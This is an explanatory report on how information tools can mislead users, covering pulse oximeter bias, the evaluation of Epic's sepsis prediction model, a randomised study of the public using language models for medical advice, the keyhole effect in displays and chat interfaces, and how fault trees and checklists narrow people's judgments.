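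The error is harder to notice once the oxygen reading is part of a larger score, because the total doesn't show that this reading may be wrong. For example, an early-warning score might give 1 point for an oxygen saturation of 94–95% and 3 points for 91% or less, with the nurse expected to call a doctor at a total of 5 or more. Suppose a patient has 3 points from pulse and breathing rate, and a true saturation of 91%. With a correct reading, the total is 6 and the nurse calls. If the oximeter shows 94%, the total is 4 and she doesn't.

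A model can learn to allow for a constant error, like that of the thermometer that always read two degrees high, but the same oximeter reading can mean different things for different patients. A model with no information about skin colour learns one average relationship between reading and risk, which in a mostly White hospital will fit White patients better. Adding skin colour as an input would let the model subtract the average error for each group, but not remove the scatter around that average. In a large study of surgical patients that the review lists, the errors had a standard deviation of 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for White patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same combination of greater bias and worse precision for Black patients on general wards run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Even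 after a recent blood test agreed with the oximeter, a later normal reading was less reassuring for a Black patient than for a White one.

Unlike a fact nobody recorded, this error can be detected if a hospital compares oximeter readings with arterial blood tests. Checking a model against the oximeter readings would not reveal the error. Doctors used oxygen thresholds to define how severe a COVID-19 case was, so a model that predicts severity from oximeter readings will look accurate if the same readings were used to classify cases as severe.

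The best remedy is a better instrument. According to Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters for Skin Tone Bias*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing on diverse skin tones in 2013, but only 25% of the clearance summaries published since 2016 contain any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour. In a 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, the agency proposed stronger but non-binding recommendations that manufacturers test more people, measure their skin tone with both a colour scale and an instrument-based calculation, and label the devices that perform comparably across groups.

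### Entries that reflect a doctor's suspicion

Medical records also show what staff did. A doctor who orders a blood culture usually suspects an infection, so the order predicts sepsis before any result comes back. A model that uses such orders can score well in a test without giving the doctor any new information.

The best-studied example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It is a form of logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 minutes. Its inputs included whether the patient had received antibiotics.

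In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured the model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports a result of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

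Part of the disagreement was about how to identify sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate blood test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.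 They calculated the model's performance three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the share of all patients who had it. Before doctors acted, the alerts identified patients with sepsis no better than picking patients at random.

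Some of the drop may have come from having less information of every kind earlier in a stay, not just less recorded suspicion. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so much of the Epic model's decline probably reflects how hard early prediction is. The extra 0.06 is better evidence than the total drop that the Epic model depended on what doctors had already done.

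A sepsis tool that uses doctors' orders as inputs can mislead them in two ways. First, a doctor may count her own suspicion twice. Suppose she puts the chance of sepsis at 30% and orders a culture, and an alert then appears. If alerts were independent evidence, and four times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it, she should raise her estimate to 63%. If the alert appeared only because of her order, she should stay at 30%. Second, a patient's score may be low because nobody has suspected sepsis and ordered anything, but a colleague could easily take it as a sign that the patient is well.

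Epic disputed the practical importance of the result. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson pointed to hospitals that had used the same model in other workflows and reported benefits for patients. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found only one study suggesting better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are more alert to sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patients survived.

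### The current version of the Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The new version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system, keeping the scores hidden so that alerts could not influence orders. Ignoring scores from after a blood culture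 or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference. Under the definition used for training, however, ignoring scores from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop is hard to interpret because a measure of precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients may have changed. The new version seems to depend much less on recorded suspicion than the first did, but it may still depend on it to some extent.

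In a hospital that uses the alerts, the outcome still depends partly on them. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

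The official start of sepsis may also be too late a benchmark. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition used to train Epic's second version. At one balanced threshold, Dutta and colleagues found a median warning of 3.4 hours. If doctors behave on the ward as they did in the survey, many would already have acted by then.

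False alarms remain common. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged in Wong and colleagues' four systems had sepsis. Measured accuracy also depends on whether one assesses patients or individual predictions. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts system both ways. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. In the second analysis, it gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts used the version without local adjustment. Locally adjusted versions did better in the other two studies, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.86 for predictions over 4 to 12 hours.

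Some newer sepsis models use language models to read doctors' and nurses' notes. Dutta and colleagues expect this to help, because notes contain facts, such as an altered mental state, that the usual fields miss. The notes also contain doctors' suspicions of infection, so a model that reads them could gain the missing facts but also rely more on those suspicions.

### Facts the user has to supply

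A chatbot that gives medical advice often has no medical record, only what the user types. A ward doctor may know that a tool lacks an important fact and allow for it, but a member of the public may not realise that the fact matters.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study, is the largest test of this problem in the medical setting described here. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly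 to a trusted website, often that of the National Health Service. Each group produced 600 responses.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no worse than these users at choosing an action and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

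The conversations show where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 percentage points disappeared before the model made a correct suggestion, and at least 34 more disappeared between the suggestion and the user's answer.

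Much of the first loss came from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say. The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a minor detail in the message, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia", instead of the main problem.

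Two conversations about bleeding around the brain show how much one fact can matter. Both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. GPT-4o advised the first user to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, since the messages were so similar, but the sudden onset was a reason for different advice. The model should probably have asked the first user how quickly the headache came on.

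When information failed to get from the models to the users, it was usually the name of the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen among them at random.

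Tests without real users did not reveal these problems. The models usually passed medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, even in scenarios where their users did badly. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results in a given scenario did not predict how people would do in it.

The participants described symptoms they had only read about. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or, if frightened, less clearly. The experiment also ran from August to October 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may ask better questions, so that users leave out less information. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher model scores on medical tests will lead to better results for users, who still have to recognise the right answer among several.

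## The keyhole effect: reading a large body of information through a small display

A tool that has every relevant fact can still mislead people if its display shows only a few of those facts at a time, a problem known as the keyhole effect.

The engineer David Woods described this problem in 1984, in work on the displays operators use to control industrial plants. As Reddy (2026) summarises it in *The Keyhole Effect*, when the information is much larger than the screen, people spend effort moving between views and tend to get lost. Suppose one screen shows the pressure in a pipe falling and another shows the water in a basement tank rising. Each change looks minor alone, but together they mean a leak. An operator could see both at a glance on a wall of gauges, but on a single monitor she has to call up one screen, remember the reading, and think to call up the other.

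Woods used "visual momentum" to mean how easily someone can relate one view to the next. *Visual Momentum Redux* (Bennett and Flach, 2012) defines it as how well an interface helps people move between the information-seeking activities their work requires. Designers can increase it by keeping each kind of information in a fixed place, giving different views common landmarks, or making neighbouring views overlap. A road atlas, for example, repeats the edge of one page on the next.

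### Knowing which data matter

Good navigation helps an operator who already knows which reading to look for. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, argue that the harder problem is knowing which data are worth looking at, because the same item can be trivial or vital depending on what else is happening. Shortly before the Apollo 11 moon landing, flight controllers discovered a set of computer alarms that could each mean many different things, so they could not decide what to do from an alarm's number alone. They wrote rules, such as ignoring a certain alarm if it appeared only once, or if it kept appearing while the other indicators looked normal. Some other alarms meant that the astronauts should abandon the landing at once.

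Woods and colleagues argue against trying to solve the problem by showing less, because taking items off one screen only moves them to another, so people have to navigate more. A filter also needs someone to decide in advance what is unimportant. During the civil war in Zaire in 1997, a little-known opposition figure named Kabila emerged as the rebel leader. A filter set up before the war could easily have dropped earlier reports of his ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda, which would have seemed minor when they came in but later helped to explain his rise.

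In a shorter article with the same title, Woods, Patterson and colleagues (2002) extend the objection to ranked lists and search engines. A ranked list depends on a general model of what is important, and such models rarely adjust to unusual situations. Search engines typically rank documents by statistical properties of the text, which are at best weakly related to its meaning.

People can be very good at spotting what matters when the display makes it visible. In August 1977, the astronomer Jerry Ehman was reading a printout from an Ohio radio telescope. It had a column for each of 50 radio channels and a new row for every 12 seconds. Each character gave the signal's strength, with letters standing for values above 9. In one column he saw 6, E, Q, U, J, 5, or 6, 14, 26, 30, 19, 5, and he wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The rise and fall matched what a fixed source in the sky would produce as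 it passed through the telescope's beam. The printout was crude, but it showed the values side by side, and Ehman knew that the background was normally random and weak.

### Ten analysts and a failed rocket

Intelligence analysts once read most of the reports on their subject. By the late 1990s, many had to search a database too large to read, choosing reports from a list of titles and dates on a small screen. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, watched ten professionals work this way. Their technical report on the experiment, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (1999), explains that agencies expected more questions with short deadlines on subjects outside their analysts' expertise.

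The analysts had between 7 and 30 years of experience. In a session of three to four hours, each prepared a spoken briefing on Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded shortly after lift-off on 4 June 1996. The briefing had to explain when and why the accident happened and what its immediate effects were. The cause was unusual in that a number representing horizontal velocity grew too large for software the engineers had reused from the slower Ariane 4.

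The database held about 2,000 documents. Roughly 60% dealt with the causes or effects of the accident, and only about 5% were irrelevant, such as articles about women named Ariane. The analysts' difficulty was therefore choosing among over a thousand relevant documents. The researchers rated nine documents as especially informative. The software let analysts search by keyword, browse by title and date, open one report at a time, and paste passages into their notes.

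Patterson and colleagues left two of the ten participants out of their analysis. One had studied a different satellite failure. The other objected to working through the small display and would not finish without a printer, because he was used to comparing printed documents side by side and marking the discrepancies on them.

The most fully described search is Participant 5's. He first searched for the European Space Agency by its initials or full name and got 725 documents. After scanning three articles to find the date of the accident, he limited the search to documents published after 1 June 1996, which left 419. He ran no more keyword searches. He opened 28 of these documents, of which 24 were relevant, pasted passages from eight into his notes, and relied mainly on three.

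In the paper's description of this search, participant 5 opened six of the nine best documents, and his searches never returned the other three. But according to a table in the same paper, his search returned seven of the nine and he opened two. Either way, he missed some of the best documents, and the screen did not indicate that he had.

Titles and dates were a poor guide to an article's quality. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little in it, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software", published four days later, was one of the nine best articles. Participant 5 described an article from 6 June as "remarkably good", but the paper lists an article with the same title and date among its examples of weak ones, because it came out too soon after the accident and contained errors.

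All eight analysts searched in much the same way. Each narrowed the search to 22 to 419 documents, opened 4 to 29, and relied mainly on one to four. The researchers checked each briefing against a list of 20 topics. The table groups the results by whether the analyst relied on any of the nine best documents.

| Analyst | Relied on any of the nine best | Minutes spent | Documents opened | Best documents opened | Topics accurate | Topics inaccurate |
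|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 73 | 29 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 68 | 15 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 96 | 28 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 7 | yes | 73 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 24 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | no | 32 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 8 | no | 27 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | no | 44 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The analysts who relied on the best documents spent more than twice as long on the task as the other analysts and opened about three times as many documents. The two groups had similar experience, averaging 10.5 and 11 years respectively. Patterson and colleagues think persistence explains the difference. They found little evidence for the nine other explanations they examined, including search skill and knowledge of the subject.

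The more persistent analysts said nothing false, but their briefings were not much fuller. On average, they covered 9 of the 20 topics accurately, compared with 7.5 for the others. (The paper gives an average of 11 for the persistent group, but its figures for the four analysts average 9.) Participant 2 opened more documents than anyone else but covered only five topics accurately.

Even that result is weaker than it looks. Three of the eight analysts made inaccurate statements, and all three were in the group of four that had not relied on the best documents. The fourth member of that group, Participant 8, worked for 27 minutes, used none of the nine best documents, and made no inaccurate statements. If the documents made no difference, all three inaccurate analysts would still end up in the same group in 10 of 70 possible arrangements, or 14% of the time. Patterson and colleagues report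 the difference as statistically significant, but an exact count is more reliable with only eight people.

The study also can't show what caused what, because the researchers formed the groups afterwards, based on how people had chosen to work. A cautious analyst might both read for longer and leave out doubtful claims. No one used a different display, so although the study shows in detail how experts go wrong when they read through a keyhole, it can't show how many of the errors a larger or better-organised screen would have prevented.

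### How the false statements arose

Some false statements came from assumptions that are usually right. One analyst told the researchers that insurance would cover the loss of the rocket's cargo, four scientific satellites called Cluster. This claim did not come from any document the analyst had opened. Satellites are often insured, but the Cluster satellites were not, because they were a unique design on the first flight of a new rocket.

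Other analysts repeated mistakes from the reports. The rocket swivelled abnormally before it exploded because its guidance system had shut down and the rocket treated the system's diagnostic messages as commands. One report mistakenly said that the system had reset itself in flight and sent out wrong commands. Participant 6 relied on this report and later opened another that contradicted it, but gave no sign of noticing the conflict. By then this analyst was reading to find out why tests had missed the software error. Participant 7 read the same report, noticed that it conflicted with another, and chose the other because it was later, untranslated and from a more authoritative source. Participant 7 did not notice that an article opened earlier supported that choice.

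An analyst can catch such a conflict only by remembering what one report said while reading another. Patterson and colleagues point out that this was especially hard because the screen could show only one report at a time. This is the study's most direct evidence of a keyhole effect, and it concerns reports the analysts had opened.

A third kind of error came from outdated information. Immediately after the accident, reports said that the Cluster programme would end. A month later, they said that one satellite might be rebuilt, and a month after that, that either one or all four might be. Seven months after the accident, the plan was to rebuild all four. Participant 6 read an early report in which a project scientist said the programme would be discontinued, opened no later reports on the subject, and told the researchers that the programme was over. This analyst stopped searching because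 the remaining reports, judging by their titles, did not seem to contain anything new.

Errors of this kind are probably the most likely to push a whole group of users in the same direction. The loss of the satellites was dramatic news, while their gradual revival was a side issue that rarely appeared in a title, so anyone who chose reports by title would tend to overestimate the damage. The usual check against a second independent source wouldn't necessarily help, because two reports from June 1996 could agree and both be out of date.

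### Zooming against multiple windows

*Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces* (Plumlee and Ware, 2006) reports a controlled comparison of two displays of the same information, although it used coloured shapes instead of reports. Volunteers saw seven small clusters of shapes on a large background, too far apart to examine together. They had to find which of six clusters exactly matched the seventh, the sample. The other five each differed from the sample in a single shape.

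With the zooming display, volunteers zoomed in on the sample, memorised what they could, zoomed out, and zoomed in on another cluster. With the multiple-window display, they opened two magnified views, kept one on the sample, and moved the other from cluster to cluster, so they could compare the two by moving their eyes.

Plumlee and Ware predicted how long each method would take from a simple formula:

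*T* = *S* + *V* × (*B* + *D*)

*T* is the total time, *S* the setup time, *V* the number of visits to a cluster, *B* the time to travel there, and *D* the time spent looking. They estimated that setup took 22 seconds with windows and 2 seconds with zooming, but that each trip took 5.2 seconds by zooming and 0.1 seconds by moving the eyes between windows. They also assumed people can hold three shapes in mind at once, so larger clusters need more visits. Including a little extra time for moving the second window, the total for clusters of *n* shapes is about 15.5 + 4.5*n* seconds for zooming and 29.0 + 0.7*n* for windows. Zooming should therefore be faster for one shape (20 seconds versus 30), and windows for seven (34 seconds versus 47).

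In an experiment with 20 people, the two methods were about equally fast at three and four shapes, as predicted. Zooming was faster with fewer shapes, and windows were faster with more. People chose a wrong cluster far more often when zooming, especially when the clusters were large, a difference the formula did not predict.

The number of visits may explain this. Plumlee and Ware calculated that someone who can remember three shapes at a time needs two visits to a matching cluster of seven to be sure of it, or four if they can remember only one. Volunteers who zoomed visited the cluster they chose 1.7 times on average, so many must have declared a match without checking every shape. In a second experiment, ten people used the windows while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked back and forth far more often than the zoomers in the first experiment had, and more often than necessary even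 for someone who could remember only one shape. They also made fewer mistakes than those zoomers.

The keyhole slowed people down, and when a second look took several seconds, they also took fewer second looks and guessed more. Participant 6 may have done something similar when the remaining titles looked unpromising, since each new report would have taken time to open and read.

The comparison with analysts is limited because the volunteers were doing a dull task with little penalty for error. Plumlee and Ware expect motivated people to make fewer mistakes. Extra windows take time to arrange, so zooming was faster for small clusters. They recommend adding views when a comparison involves more than two or three features and the alternative takes more than a second or two, as flipping between web pages does.

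### Chat as a keyhole

A chat window can be a very narrow keyhole, because each new answer pushes the earlier ones off the screen. Reddy, chief scientist at Cornerstone AI Labs, argues that this makes chat a poor way to explore data, although he thinks it works well for stating what one wants and for summing up results. He measures the problem with a formula for overload:

*O* = max(0, *m* − *v* − *W*)

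Here *m* is the number of items a person needs to reason correctly, *v* is the number visible without scrolling, and *W* is the number the person can hold in working memory, which Reddy puts at about four.

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to help explain a fall in sales. She needs to keep track of three filters, a date range, two charts and two possible explanations, so *m* = 8. Only the latest answer is on the screen, so *v* = 1. Overload is then 8 − 1 − 4 = 3, so three items are neither visible nor remembered. If one of them is a filter she set ten messages ago to show only European customers, she may report a worldwide fall in sales that happened only in Europe.

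Reddy's main remedy is a sidebar that always shows the active filters and settings. In his example, the sidebar raises *v* to 4 and reduces overload to zero, but that result depends heavily on *W*. Plumlee and Ware concluded that people who also had to navigate could reliably hold only about one visual object in mind. Their number is not interchangeable with Reddy's, because they counted shapes and he counts filters and hypotheses. Still, the table shows how much a lower *W* would matter.

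| Display | Items visible (*v*) | Overload if *W* = 4 | Overload if *W* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Chat with a sidebar | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Full dashboard | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Reddy calls his values illustrative, and nobody has yet tested his predictions on current chat tools that also have side panels. He predicts that people using only chat will draw more conclusions under filters they have forgotten and will hold on longer to the first explanation they see. He also suggests that the chance of error rises with overload *O* as 1 − e^(−λ*O*), where λ is a constant that experiments would have to determine. This formula gives a zero chance of error when overload is zero, so it can only describe the errors that overload adds.

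The evidence is mixed. Reddy cites a 2022 experiment by Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres in which people found chatbots more mentally demanding than menus for the same tasks. But he also discusses StatZ, a guided conversational tool for statistics that reportedly beat established point-and-click programs on both speed and accuracy, particularly for beginners. He attributes this to StatZ's built-in expert knowledge, which he says leaves users with less to keep in mind and effectively raises *v*. He may be right, but if good advice counts as something visible, the formula can be made to fit almost any result. A fair test would have to fix *m* and *v* before the experiment.

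The formula also can be applied only if someone knows which items belong in *m*. Knowing this is the harder problem, which Woods and colleagues identified in 1998. Participant 6 never learned that there was a plan to rebuild the Cluster satellites, so a sidebar listing everything this analyst had found would not have corrected the false conclusion.

### Summaries of many documents

A summary written by a language model can worsen the keyhole effect. An analyst with a list of 419 titles can at least see how many reports remain unopened, but someone who reads only a summary cannot, and so has less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

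Patterson and colleagues noted in 2001 that many proposed solutions to data overload would have a machine summarise the important points of each message. They thought a useful tool should do the more difficult job of drawing attention to important information that people don't know to look for, helping them keep track of conflicts and updates, and discouraging them from ending the search too soon.

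Suppose seven reports from June say that the Cluster satellite programme is over, and three later ones say that engineers will rebuild the satellites. Even if a tool summarised each report perfectly, a manager who read only the first seven summaries would wrongly conclude that the programme was over. If the tool combined all ten reports into one summary and gave the most space to the most common claim, it would mislead readers even though every sentence had a source. The Ariane analysts read original reports, so their briefings cannot show how often readers would notice such an omission.

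A better summary would give the date of each claim and state that the three most recent reports contradict the other seven. Woods and colleagues similarly propose that the computer arrange document lists by source, date, length and keywords, which it can identify reliably, and leave the analyst to judge overall relevance.

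## How lists, categories and defaults limit what people consider

A list can mislead people by leaving out possibilities. Much of the research on this uses fault trees, which are diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces a fault tree for radioactive waste buried in a salt mine, with branches for causes such as volcanic activity, a meteorite and accidental drilling. Whoever draws the tree has to decide which branches to include, and one omitted branch can matter more than all the others.

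At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. A fault tree that treated the five as independent, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, would put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 10 billion. Adding a branch for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables them together would make the total about a million times higher.

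### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing branches. Their tree divided the reasons a car might fail to start into six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students, who were warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by starting failure belonged to each branch.

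One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Students who allowed for the missing causes would have raised "all other problems" by the combined share of the three missing branches. The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The first five columns of the table come from the 1980 account, and the last is calculated from them.

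| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the removal | "Other" as judged | Share of the missing probability that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

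People who saw a pruned tree assigned most of the missing branches' probability to the branches that remained. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%. A second study found the same shift, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failure was less likely overall. A garage owner using such a tree could therefore stock the wrong spare parts and too few of them.

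Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "other", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. But the mechanics still missed more than half of it, and the size of their advantage is uncertain because only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

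The experiment used other people's judgments of the full tree as its benchmark. Nobody checked those judgments against repair records, so the full tree may have been misleading too. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that the same set of causes seemed more important when presented as two branches instead of one.

### Why the missing causes don't come back

Researchers have disagreed about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three explanations.

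There are three possible reasons why people give "other" a small share when a tree of causes is missing branches. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who sees the word "ignition" thinks of worn spark plugs, but may never think of them without it. The second is ambiguity. If a thief has drained the fuel tank, the cause belongs under mischief on the full tree, but it fits reasonably well under the fuel system on a tree without a mischief branch. Some of the apparent error would then be sensible reclassification. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and so give "other" a small share.

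Russo and Kolzow tested credibility by varying how believable the cover story was, and separately isolated availability by having people generate causes. The distinction matters for anyone designing a form, because a warning that the list is incomplete could reduce misplaced trust but won't remind people of missing causes such as spark plugs.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased on pruned trees, though in its experiment they still didn't adjust completely. This fits the mechanics' results. It is also what we would expect if availability contributed to the bias, because experts can recall more of the missing causes. But it doesn't rule out the other two explanations. For example, experts are also less likely to trust a poor diagram.

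### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, describe a bias that can explain why splitting a branch makes it look more important even when there are no missing causes to forget. When people divide probability among a set of categories, they lean towards giving each category the same share, so the probability they give an event depends on the choice of categories. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence. They suspect that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know.

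A simple formula captures the idea:

judged probability = λ × (1/*n*) + (1 − λ) × belief

Here *n* is the number of categories, "belief" is the probability the person would give if the categories had no influence, and λ is how strongly the categories pull the person's answer towards equal shares, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind, which combines a person's support for an event with a prior term.

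Suppose an investigator believes there is a 10% chance that sabotage caused a power cut, and λ, the weight she gives to an even split across the listed causes, is 0.3. On a form with four possible causes, she would give sabotage 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10% = 14.5%. On a form with eight, she would give it 0.3 × 12.5% + 0.7 × 10% = 10.75%, even though she has learned nothing new about the power cut.

Splitting a category has a larger effect, because each new category gets its own share of the probability. If an idea occupies *k* of the *n* categories, its total is λ × (*k*/*n*) + (1 − λ) × belief, where λ is the weight given to an even split across the categories. For example, suppose a doctor believes infection is 40% likely and λ is 0.3. On a form with four possible diagnoses, one of which is infection, she would put infection at 35.5%. If the form's designers replaced "infection" with chest, urinary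 and other infections, the form would have six categories and her total for infection would rise to 43%. In a hospital that gives antibiotics above 40%, this patient would get them only if the doctor used the second form.

The formula can't explain the results from the pruned fault trees, however. Those trees had four categories, so someone who knew nothing about cars and split the delays evenly would have given "other" 25%. All three groups in the table gave it less. A pull towards equal shares could move their estimates towards 25% but not below it, so something else must have kept them low. People may have forgotten the missing causes, or they may have trusted the tree.

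*Interior Additivity* aims to reduce the bias with a method that follows from the same algebra. Suppose the doctor answers two separate yes-or-no questions: whether the patient has an infection, and whether he has either an infection or a blood clot. Each question has two categories, so each answer contains the same unwanted term, λ/2. If she believes a clot is 10% likely and the two conditions can't occur together, her answers are 43% and 50%. Subtracting the first from the second removes the unwanted term and leaves 7%, which is 0.7 × 10%. If this were done for every diagnosis, the differences would all be too small by the same factor, and rescaling them to add up to 100% would recover her beliefs. The method depends on λ staying the same from one question to the next, which may not be true of real people. It also takes far more questions than doctors on a busy ward would tolerate.

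The bias affects choices as well as estimates. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping options differently changed how people divided money among beneficiaries and what they picked from a menu. The effect was weaker among people with more experience telling the options apart. A form's categories should therefore influence trainees, and experts working outside their own field, the most.

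### Fraud checklists in auditing

Auditors have long used lists of warning signs, or "red flags", to judge the risk that a company's managers are committing fraud. In 1989 the accounting researcher Karen Pincus published an experiment in which some auditors used a red-flag questionnaire and others did not. It used one case that involved fraud and one that didn't. The auditors with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. Yet the questionnaire made no difference to their assessments of the honest company, and in the fraud case they did worse than the auditors without it.

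Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, reached a similar result with 69 auditors and a real fraud case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken enforcement action. They independently varied whether auditors had a standard risk checklist, organised by the categories in the American auditing standard of the time, and whether they had a standard audit program, a ready-made list of procedures. Each auditor assessed the risk of fraud and then designed a set of procedures, which the researchers compared with a benchmark that an expert panel had validated.

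Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard program designed less effective procedures than those without it, and they were no more willing to call in fraud specialists, who might have made up for the weakness.

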